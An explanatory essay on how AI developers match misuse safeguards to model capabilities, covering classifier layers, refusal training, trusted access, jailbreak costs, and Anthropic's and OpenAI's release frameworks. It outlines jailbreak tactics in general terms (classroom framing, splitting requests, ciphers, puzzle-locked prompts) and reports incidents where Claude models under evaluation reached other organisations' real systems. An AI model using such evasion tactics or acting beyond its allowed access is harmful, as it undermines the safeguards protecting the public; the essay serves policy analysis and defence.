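# What it would mean for safeguards to match a model's capabilities

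## Safeguards, capability thresholds and the promise to match them

When a new AI model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, its developer may withhold it, or offer it only to chosen organisations, until the developer judges its safeguards good enough. A safeguard is any measure that stops or deters harmful use of a model's abilities, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or guarding the files that contain it. By 2026 leading developers were publicly stating this condition for release, often saying that more capable models must have stronger safeguards.

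Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced in April, is an early example. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave a new model called Claude Mythos Preview to some fifty organisations for defensive security work. It hoped eventually to offer models of that class to all its users, but said that it first needed progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), dated 22 May, said that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough for such models. Eighteen days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards "now robust enough for a general release". Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing it now because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".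 Anthropic had not said in either the April or the May statement what test result would count as strong enough.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, shortly before the company released GPT-6 Astra, ends with a call for "safeguards that keep pace with capability" and for a willingness to slow down when protections fall short. OpenAI returned to the phrase in October in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which asks governments to help ensure that safety keeps pace.

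On a stricter reading, safeguards would have to be as capable as the model they guard. Neither company's release statements go that far. The closest wording is in two descriptions of method, which concern how safeguards might improve and set no bar for release. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it answers. They expect the assessments to improve as the models do, because the same model does both jobs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) expresses a similar hope that models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models, and that this will let safeguards "scale with model capability". Even a safeguard as capable as the model could be unreliable, because a message that persuades a model to help with an attack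 may also persuade it that the conversation was harmless.

### One request through the layers

Suppose someone asks a model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital network's remote-login software and write a program that exploits it. Developers use several safeguards against such requests because they expect each one to miss some.

The earliest safeguard a developer can apply is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the relevant material. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the limits of filtering in its report on mitigations. Much of the same material is also used to teach defence, and a model can assemble a dangerous skill from sources that look harmless individually.

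How a request is handled can depend on the account that sent it. OpenAI, for example, has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. An input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, also scores requests for danger. If the classifier flags a request, the system can block it or trigger a fallback, in which a weaker model answers instead. Fable 5 falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

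If the classifier misses the request, the model itself may decline. Developers train it to do so by showing it examples of good refusals and rewarding it for refusing well. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this training changes what the model tends to do but leaves its underlying ability intact, and a few dozen harmful examples in later training can sometimes undo it. A model can also refuse only part of a request. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) describes a method for training the model on the safety of its answer. Its example is a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from a student or from someone building a bomb.

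Activation classifiers can inspect a model's internal signals, the numbers it computes to produce each word, while it generates a reply. OpenAI added them with GPT-5.6, a predecessor of Astra, to guard against cyber abuse. It also uses them in its research environment to catch misbehaviour by the models themselves. There they run on every token, or fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that are slower and use more computing. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers.

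An output classifier then checks the answer and can cut it off partway. It can also err by blocking legitimate requests, which is usually called over-refusal. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) described asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The reply stopped mid-sentence, and the commenter guessed that mention of "biological monitoring" had set off a bioengineering filter. Anthropic knowingly accepted some over-refusal with Fable 5, whose safeguards it tuned to be stricter than it thought ideal.

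An attacker can also spread the work over many requests, so that no single one looks alarming. Offline monitoring searches stored traffic for such patterns, which is partly why Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days. For business customers that allow no retention, the company is publicly testing a tool that flags misuse across requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Self-assessment works at this stage too. On Fable 5, Zhang and colleagues set it to raise false alarms 1% of the time, and it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, including 94% of the high-priority ones. Because these figures measure self-assessment against another classifier, they don't account for harm that both systems miss. When monitoring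 does find an attacker, the developer can close the account, but this does little if the attacker can easily open a new one.

Under trusted access, by contrast, the developer vets a user and then lifts blocks that stay in place for everyone else. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers of such access since October 2026, and OpenAI offers advanced cyber work through its Daybreak Blue programme.

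The controls that act on live traffic work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone who obtains the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, can run it privately and switch the safeguards off. Security against theft is therefore also a safeguard, although the Frontier Model Forum leaves organisational security out of its catalogue. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, draws the boundary differently again and includes pre-release evaluations among five current safeguard practices. An evaluation doesn't stop attackers by itself, but the developer can learn from it which of the other measures are needed.

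### Thresholds, uplift and jailbreaks

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will require stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and finds such thresholds in most of them. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help.

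To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, testers usually need the model with its refusals and filters removed. Published capability scores can therefore describe a model that most customers never use. OpenAI says Astra's exploit-writing results reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. Testing without safeguards also carries its own risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cyber evaluations in which Claude models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the open internet. In four incidents, they gained access to other organisations' real systems.

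Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools already available. An intruder who would need a month with search engines and older models, but only a day with the new one, gets a great deal of uplift, while an expert who needs a day either way gets none. In the Fable 5 announcement, Anthropic describes uplift more narrowly, as help that malicious actors could not have received from other sources. This leaves out the benefit to an attacker when help that was already available becomes faster or cheaper to use.

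A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. The person asking about the hospital might present the job as a classroom exercise, or split it into ten innocent-looking steps. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

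A universal jailbreak is one method that works on nearly all harmful requests in a domain, such as a fixed block of text that gets a model to answer any question about attacking computers when pasted in front of it. It matters more than a phrasing that works on a single request because the attacker can reuse it. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. By that account, a good safeguard has a high evasion cost, meaning the time, money and risk an attacker must spend to get blocked help, even if some attacks still succeed.

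### The shift of 2025

According to Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, a developer can show either that a model lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe even if it has them. For most of the short history of these policies, until about May 2025, companies relied on the first argument, so little depended on how well their safeguards worked. Within roughly three months, four of them had moved to the second for biological weapons: Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI with Grok 4 in August. They now said that these models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to create such weapons, but that safeguards prevented extremists from getting that help.

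Models may have had dangerous capabilities before the companies acknowledged them. Stein-Perlman argues that the companies had never shown the previous generation of models to be harmless. He points to a virology test on which frontier models outperformed almost all expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialties.

The same happened with cyberattack capabilities some months later. By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and Astra became the first at Critical. The number of companies with frontier safety frameworks also more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12 by November, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

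Under the older claim, the model could give an attacker little help, so a filter that let some harmful requests through did little damage. Under the newer claim, the developer accepts that the model may have dangerous capabilities and relies on safeguards to prevent their misuse. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage procedure. Developers first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they assess the mitigations and decide whether the residual risk, the expected harm that remains with the safeguards in place, is acceptable. Once each new flagship model crosses the threshold, the release decision depends on the second stage.

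That second stage needs a different kind of evidence. A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try to draw it out, whereas a claim about safeguards is partly a forecast about strangers who will keep looking for ways around them after release. In August 2025 Stein-Perlman found the published support uneven. OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, offered decent evidence of robustness, though in his view it fell short of a full safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards. He called xAI's claims dubious because Grok still answered direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin, though he allowed that its filters might be narrow on purpose. He was harsher about protection against theft of model weights. For example, Anthropic's security standard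 did not cover theft by many of its own insiders, and he argued that outsiders who can hack an insider would get the same access.

Stein-Perlman himself thinks that misuse through a developer's own service is a fairly small problem compared with stolen weights and misaligned models. One of his reasons is based on marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what other models and tools already make possible. Attackers can use openly published, stolen or poorly guarded models, so a developer only needs to avoid helping them more than those models do. This argument is weaker for a model that is much more capable than the alternatives. Anthropic described Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

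### Two domains

Developers now face the question in earnest in two areas, biological and chemical weapons and cyberattack. Both involve dual-use requests, which help or harm depending on who sends them, but cyber involves far more. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can patch it, and may need a working exploit to prove that it is serious. An article in Just Security says that AI-enabled vulnerability discovery can be used to patch software at scale almost as readily as to hack it, and suggests that other risks may need a different response. In their first month with Mythos Preview, Anthropic and its partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. A filter strict enough to stop every attacker from finding such vulnerabilities would also have stopped Anthropic and its partners from finding them.

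In biology, blocking a narrow set of weapons-related questions was long enough for Anthropic, but it may no longer be. Mythos 5 proved good at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. For now, Fable 5 therefore hands most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, which leaves ordinary researchers with less capable help. In cybersecurity, it was never easy to pick out a narrow set of requests to block. The hospital's own security team might send the same request as an intruder, word for word, and a classifier that sees only the text can't tell them apart.

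## What "match" could mean

A promise to match safeguards to a model's capabilities has at least six possible meanings. Some concern the quality of the safeguards, and others concern what an attacker gains or how much harm results. With the same release, a developer can keep the promise in one sense and break it in another, so a developer that doesn't say which sense it means hasn't committed itself to much.

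### Six readings

In the most literal sense, matching means parity, so the system that guards a model must be as skilled as the model itself. *Jailbroken* (2023), a paper on why safety training fails, argues that "safety-capability parity" may be necessary against deliberate misuse, because attackers will exploit any ability that the model has and its safety mechanisms lack. For example, if an attacker writes a request in an obscure cipher that the model can read and the classifier can't, the classifier will find nothing to flag. The paper also argues that building a larger model won't fix this, because safety training may not generalise as broadly as the model's abilities do.

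In a tiered system, a developer lists safeguards for each capability tier. Its safeguards match the model's capability when it has put in place everything listed for the tier the model has reached. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, calls for measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

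Tiers are fairly easy to check, but someone has to choose the lists, and even a complete list may be too weak. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability thresholds are a proxy for risk. They capture the possibility of harm but often leave out outside factors, such as who is likely to attack. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) instead defines the tiers by expected harm, but still fixes the response to each tier in advance.

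In the offset sense, safeguards match a model's capability if getting around them takes an attacker at least as much effort as the model's help would save. If the model would save an intruder twenty days of work, but a working jailbreak takes twenty-five days to find, the intruder is better off without the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts could settle the clear cases with this comparison and keep a quantitative model for the closer ones. The result depends on whether each attacker has to find their own jailbreak. If somebody posts a universal one online, the next attacker can use it without spending twenty-five days searching.

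Equivalence requires that the new model, with its safeguards on, be no more useful to an attacker than a weaker model whose risk the developer has already accepted. Clymer and colleagues state a version of this aim, saying that safeguards should leave a risk comparable to that of a less capable model without safeguards. Falling back to a weaker model is one way to pursue this aim.

The European Commission's chapter contains a similar-sounding provision for "similarly safe or safer" models, which frees developers from some duties, such as external evaluation. But a model qualifies only if it scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of both general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The provision therefore doesn't cover a much stronger model, even if its safeguards block dangerous help.

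On the residual-risk reading, safeguards match capability when the residual risk stays below a limit the developer set in advance. Clymer and colleagues call this limit T and leave open whether to measure it in deaths per year or financial damage. Safety regulators in other industries already use numerical limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the American rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how AI developers could also set numerical limits, and adds that they could use several to create tiers of risk with a rule for each.

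Measures that have nothing to do with the model also help meet a limit on harm. If hospitals patch their login software faster, expected harm falls even though the model is as easy to jailbreak as before. Clymer and colleagues include such measures in their calculation as reductions in an attack's chance of success or the damage it does.

Finally, a developer may mean that its release adds no marginal risk. Whether that is true depends on which models and tools the developer counts as already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently specify which they use. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list other baselines,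 including human performance and the developer's own previous model. They explain that such comparisons are appealing because catastrophes are rare, which makes absolute risk very hard to estimate, while a difference between two models may still be measurable.

Equivalence requires a reference model whose risk somebody has judged acceptable, but a marginal-risk comparison can use anything an attacker can get, including a model that nobody should have released.

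Developers can also combine these readings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI gives each capability threshold its own class of safeguards and requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This combines tiers with a residual-risk standard, although the standard relies on a judgement of what is sufficient instead of a numerical T.

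### Is parity coherent?

The everyday idea behind parity is that safeguards should be as strong as the model is capable. One argument holds that this comparison makes no sense:

1. To say that one thing matches another is to say that they are equal in some quantity, which requires a common scale.
2. Developers score capability by the tasks a model completes, such as the share of software flaws it can exploit.
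3. They score safeguards by the attacks that fail, or by what it costs to find an attack that works.
4. No exchange rate connects tasks completed with attacks stopped.
5. So the claim that a model's safeguards match its capability is neither true nor false, like the claim that a bridge is as strong as a lorry is fast.

Developers measure safeguards and capabilities separately. Google DeepMind judges its safeguards by red-teaming, in which testers attack them, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

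The results of safeguard tests are very different from capability scores. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search through combinations of known tricks at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither this search nor a second one guided by experts found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Google could not tell from any coding or biology test score whether $278 is enough.

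The premise about exchange rates is the weak one. An analyst can convert both measurements into attacker effort by estimating how many days the model's help would save and how many days it takes to get past the safeguards. The analyst can also convert them into expected harm by estimating the harm that the unsafeguarded model would do and subtracting what the safeguards prevent. The conversion is difficult, and Shah and colleagues say that more research is needed to relate difficulty of access to overall risk, but a quantity can be well defined even when it is hard to estimate.

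But the conversion changes the claim. If both sides are measured in days, the analyst is checking for offset, meaning that evasion takes at least as many days as the help saves. If the unit is expected harm, the analyst is assessing residual risk, a single figure for the harm that remains, which has to be judged against a limit. Neither calculation requires knowing how skilled the guard is. The objection shows that "match" can have a definite meaning, but that meaning is no longer parity.

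Defenders of parity can also argue that the idea is coherent when the safeguard is itself a language model, because testers can give it the same tasks as the model it protects and compare their scores. By this measure, a model that checks its own conversations has parity automatically. But the argument doesn't cover safeguards such as identity checks, which can't be scored on writing exploits, and it gives no reason to want equal scores.

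### Equal skill and effective blocking

A safeguard can block help that it could not provide itself. To stop a request for an exploit, a classifier has to recognise the request, which is often much easier than writing the exploit. If the developer closes an attacker's account, that account gets no further help, however capable the model is and however simple the rule for closing it. The Frontier Model Forum lists linear probes among the detection methods that developers use. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal signals and raises a flag when the sum is high. It can do almost nothing without the model, but it can use what the model has already worked out, so a cipher that defeats a text filter may not defeat the probe. The Forum gives no figures for how well such probes work.

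The strongest argument on the other side comes from theoretical computer science. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball and Gluch (2025) prove that, for some language models, attackers can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. For example, a harmful request could be locked inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter doesn't. Ball and Gluch also find obstacles to filtering outputs, and they conclude that an aligned system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement.

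Their conclusion concerns filters outside the model. Probes that read the model's internal signals and customer vetting that doesn't examine prompts are different kinds of safeguards. The proof shows that vulnerable models exist, but not how common they are among the products people use. It is a good reason not to rely on a weak text filter alone, particularly as models become more capable relative to their filters. Shah and colleagues likewise expect supervision to become harder as the gap in capability widens. But other safeguards can block misuse without being as skilled as the model.

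Equal skill isn't sufficient either. Suppose a guard is as able as the model and misses only one harmful request in 1,000. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries has a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting at least one past it. The developer can reduce this risk without a more skilled guard by adding a simple rule that closes any account after twenty blocked requests. The chance of success per account then drops to about 2%, and the attacker needs fifty accounts to get back to 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and this can help either side. Attackers learn from their failures, while a guard that blocks one version of a request will probably block close variants too.

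An improvement that strengthens the guard may also help the attacker. *Jailbroken* anticipates an arms race in which people use models to generate attacks on the models' own safety mechanisms. Language models already automated parts of some attacks in the paper.

### Three test cases

The differences between the readings are easiest to see in hypothetical releases. In the first, the upgrade, a developer replaces its model with a much stronger one but keeps the same safeguards, which take an attacker ten days to get past. The old model's help saved an attacker six days, while the new model's saves forty, and nothing as good is available elsewhere.

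In the second case, a developer puts strong safeguards on its model, but anyone can download an equally capable model and run it without safeguards.

In the third case, the funded team, bypassing the safeguards costs $200,000, which a well-funded group can afford but a novice can't. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available.

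| Reading | Upgrade | Free equal | Funded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fails if the guard was only level with the old model | Depends only on the guard's skill | Depends only on the guard's skill |
| Tiers | Passes unless the new model crosses a threshold | Passes if the list is complete | Depends on which attackers the threshold covers |
| Offset | Fails, with 10 days of evasion against 40 saved | Passes, because the help saves nothing | Passes for novices; for the team, depends on what the help is worth |
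| Equivalence | Fails if the old model is the reference | Passes if the safeguards hold the help down to the reference model's level | Passes for novices, probably fails for the team |
| Residual risk | Risk rises, and the release fails if it exceeds the limit | Passes if harm done with this model stays under the limit | Depends on how many such teams exist and what they could do |
| No marginal risk | Fails | Passes on a post-AI baseline; otherwise depends on the safeguards | Depends on what the team can already get |

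Tiers give the most surprising result for the upgrade. If a developer sets its thresholds far apart, it can make a model much more dangerous without having to add any safeguards, as long as the model stays below the next threshold. The upgrade might also pass under residual risk if the old model was well below the limit. Under offset, the old model had four days to spare, but the new one is thirty days short.

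Developers change their safeguards between versions, sometimes with uneven results. When Timm and colleagues compared two versions of Grok, expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, which included chemical weapons and cyberattack, the newer model had at least as many as the older one. A developer therefore has to apply any of these readings to each domain separately.

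A model with a free equivalent meets the offset standard even without safeguards, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere for free saves no effort by using it. By that standard alone, the developer could switch the safeguards off. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cautions that comparing an open model with existing models at the time of release doesn't settle how much harm it could cause later.

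Williams and colleagues name three conditions for that step to be safe: attackers must know about the unguarded model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Running a downloaded model can take computing equipment and technical skill that using an online chatbot doesn't. The European Commission allows only part of the inference. Developers that follow its code don't have to secure the weights of a model that is inferior to a downloadable one, but they still need safeguards against misuse. The exemption for weights doesn't cover a model that merely equals the downloadable one.

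Comparing new models with existing ones becomes a bigger problem over many releases. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10% over the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high as it started. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the baseline for the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also warns that comparisons with earlier AI systems can gradually normalise intolerable risks. A pre-AI baseline avoids this problem because it doesn't move with each release. Under that baseline, a new model that is only as capable as a freely available one passes only if its own safeguards are good enough.

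Even an accurate finding of no marginal risk may not excuse the developer. Williams and colleagues give the analogy of a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mining company can argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

With the funded team, the main difficulty is deciding which attackers count. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* finds that developers often don't make clear whether a threshold refers to a novice or an expert using the model. Under tiers, two developers with identical models and safeguards could therefore reach opposite verdicts if one wrote its threshold about lone novices and the other about organised groups. Under offset, the answer depends on the team's alternatives. A team that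 would save a year might think that worth $200,000, but experts who would save a few days have little reason to spend that much.

To estimate residual risk, a developer has to add up the harm from every kind of attacker, and a few capable attackers can account for most of the total. Suppose a model without safeguards raises the chance of success by 1 in 100,000 for each of 500 attempts a year by novices, and by 1 in 100 for each of two attempts a year by funded teams. The novices then account for 0.005 expected extra successes a year and the teams for 0.02, so safeguards that stopped every novice but no team would remove only a fifth of the expected extra successes. Clymer and colleagues restrict their safety case to novices, but their hypothetical developer has to justify that restriction by showing, from tests of dangerous capabilities, that the model can't add to the risk in any other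 way.

### What the loose phrase gets right

The claim that safeguards must keep pace with capability is partly right, because a jailbreak is worth more to an attacker when the model can do more for them. A $58 bypass becomes a better bargain each time the model's dangerous abilities improve. If nothing else changes, safeguards that were only just strong enough for one model will be too weak for a more dangerous successor.

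But the required strength doesn't have to rise in proportion to general capability. A bypass is worth hardly any more to someone attacking a hospital when the model gets better at translating poetry, but its value may jump in a single release if the model can carry out the whole attack for the first time. The required strength can even fall, for instance if the hospital replaces its vulnerable login software before an attacker exploits it.

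## What developers' frameworks require before release

Developers set out their release conditions in safety frameworks, which are published policies where they name the capabilities they consider most dangerous and explain how they will handle them. Anthropic and OpenAI define capability thresholds in theirs, sometimes with numbers. Neither gives a figure for how much risk may remain once the safeguards are working, so each company's leaders must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for each release.

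### Anthropic's fixed safeguard levels

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, applied that promise through tiered standards. For example, once a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic had to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which had one part for deployment and another for protecting the model's weights.

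Anthropic also committed to showing that a new model was well below the threshold or, if it couldn't, treating the model as though it had crossed it. If Anthropic then couldn't meet ASL-3 at once, it could use a stopgap that gave the same assurance, such as switching to a less capable model in one domain. Without an adequate stopgap, it had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights.

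The deployment half had seven criteria. Anthropic had to map the ways an attacker could cause a catastrophe with the model, build several layers of defence, and test them by red-teaming. It also had to fix jailbreaks promptly and specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was staying within the accepted range of risk. The other two criteria covered trusted users, who might get a version with fewer safeguards, and copies of the model running on other companies' systems.

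The red-teaming criterion came closest to testing whether safeguards match capability. Testers had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently get help that "greatly increases" their ability to cause a catastrophe compared with other available tools. Anthropic did not quantify either phrase. In a footnote, it said a principled pass mark would depend on other factors, such as how good its monitoring was and how fast it could respond to jailbreaks.

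If testers need forty hours to find a jailbreak, that may be plenty for a developer that would notice and block it within a day, but far too little for one that would take three months. This is a good reason not to impose the same number on every company, but a weaker reason for Anthropic not to set a pass mark for itself, since it can measure its own response times.

Version 2.2 mixed three of the readings of "match". It was organised in tiers, its stated purpose was to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, and its red-teaming criterion measured marginal risk against other tools. The tiers set outcomes that Anthropic had to argue it had achieved, which had replaced detailed operational requirements in October 2024. An outsider could therefore see which criteria applied but couldn't easily check whether Anthropic had met them.

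Anthropic was more specific about attackers in the half of the standard that protected the weights. That half covered criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state programmes that attacked many targets. Anthropic excluded states that targeted it specifically, along with about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, because it expected a model at this threshold to add little to what these attackers could already do.

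In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded insiders who could get access to the systems that process the weights. It argued that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. The argument fails if a thief posts the weights online, because anyone can then download an unguarded copy.

### From fixed levels to a "strong argument"

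Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Anthropic writes that listing specific controls for future levels of capability had proved "overly rigid". It now prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about the risk, and which attackers the argument should cover. For each threshold, Anthropic gives a plan that it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

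For known kinds of chemical and biological weapon, the recommendation is that a developer make a "strong argument" that individual users and relatively small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. Anthropic expects this to require a strong case that the safeguards are difficult to get around reliably and for long.

This is closest to the marginal-risk reading, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the baseline includes competitors' models. If it does, the standard becomes much easier to meet once someone else releases a comparable model without safeguards.

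Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold sets a minimum. Anthropic will keep its classifiers at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it first used for this purpose. It will also maintain vetted access, red-teaming, security controls and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks. This minimum doesn't depend on what the model can do, so a developer with a similar one would still meet it in the upgrade case described earlier, where the new model was far more useful to an attacker and the safeguards hadn't changed. Anthropic says it expects to satisfy the stricter recommendation continuously as well, but can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

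At higher thresholds, the recommended safeguards have to withstand stronger attackers. The next threshold concerns new kinds of weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a specialist with expertise that perhaps only hundreds of people in the world have. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. Safeguards should make it unlikely that even these teams could reliably jailbreak the model. Security should be roughly at SL4, a demanding level on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

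The highest threshold is for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. At that threshold, the argument has to cover every user, including those backed by the most powerful states, and malicious insiders up to and including the company's chief executive.

Anthropic's own plan is less demanding at the middle threshold. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong as the existing ones to a wider set of uses, and share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers. The filters would cover more requests but wouldn't have to be harder to get past. Anthropic also doesn't say here, as it does elsewhere, that it expects to meet the industry standard. For the highest threshold, it sets harder goals, such as making its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined.

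Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for the two kinds of chemical and biological weapon, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research, but not for cyberattack. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, but set no required standard for them. In June, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards were robust enough for general release. That claim can't be checked against a cyber standard in the policy, even though the hacking ability of Mythos-class models was a main reason for holding them back.

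Under the new policy, Anthropic also considers benefits, which are not part of any of the six readings. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its models, in which it must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic could therefore accept a model that leaves more risk than its predecessor if it thought the model did enough good.

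### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) defines two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. By severe harm, OpenAI means an outcome that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development.

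In biology, OpenAI also assumes a more skilled attacker at the higher threshold. High concerns novices with a basic technical background who want to create a known threat, while Critical includes experts who want to develop a new and highly dangerous one. The cyber thresholds mostly describe what the model can do, whoever is using it. For example, a model can reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal, in which case the user would need very little skill.

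To show that its safeguards are sufficient against misuse, OpenAI has to address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of three claims:

- **Robustness.** The person who wants to break into the hospital's network can't get an exploit, because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks.
- **Usage monitoring.** The model may help the intruder, but OpenAI detects and stops the misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
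- **Trust-based access.** Only people whom OpenAI has reason to trust can get the exploit-writing capability at all.

OpenAI lists examples of evidence for each claim, including how often red-teamers succeed with given resources, how quickly the company patches a known jailbreak, and how many accounts testers can open without detection. Most of these concern the resources an attacker would need to evade safeguards, which is half of what an offset comparison needs. The framework has no step for comparing those resources with the value of the model's help to the attacker. A parallel set of claims covers harm by a misaligned model, such as that the model can't act autonomously or that monitors would catch it.

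In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced this version and promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new text clearly better than the old one, but objected that its sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". This is a fair criticism of the published text, because OpenAI says it will choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard but leaves those thresholds out of the framework. OpenAI may have demanding thresholds internally, but readers can't tell from the framework.

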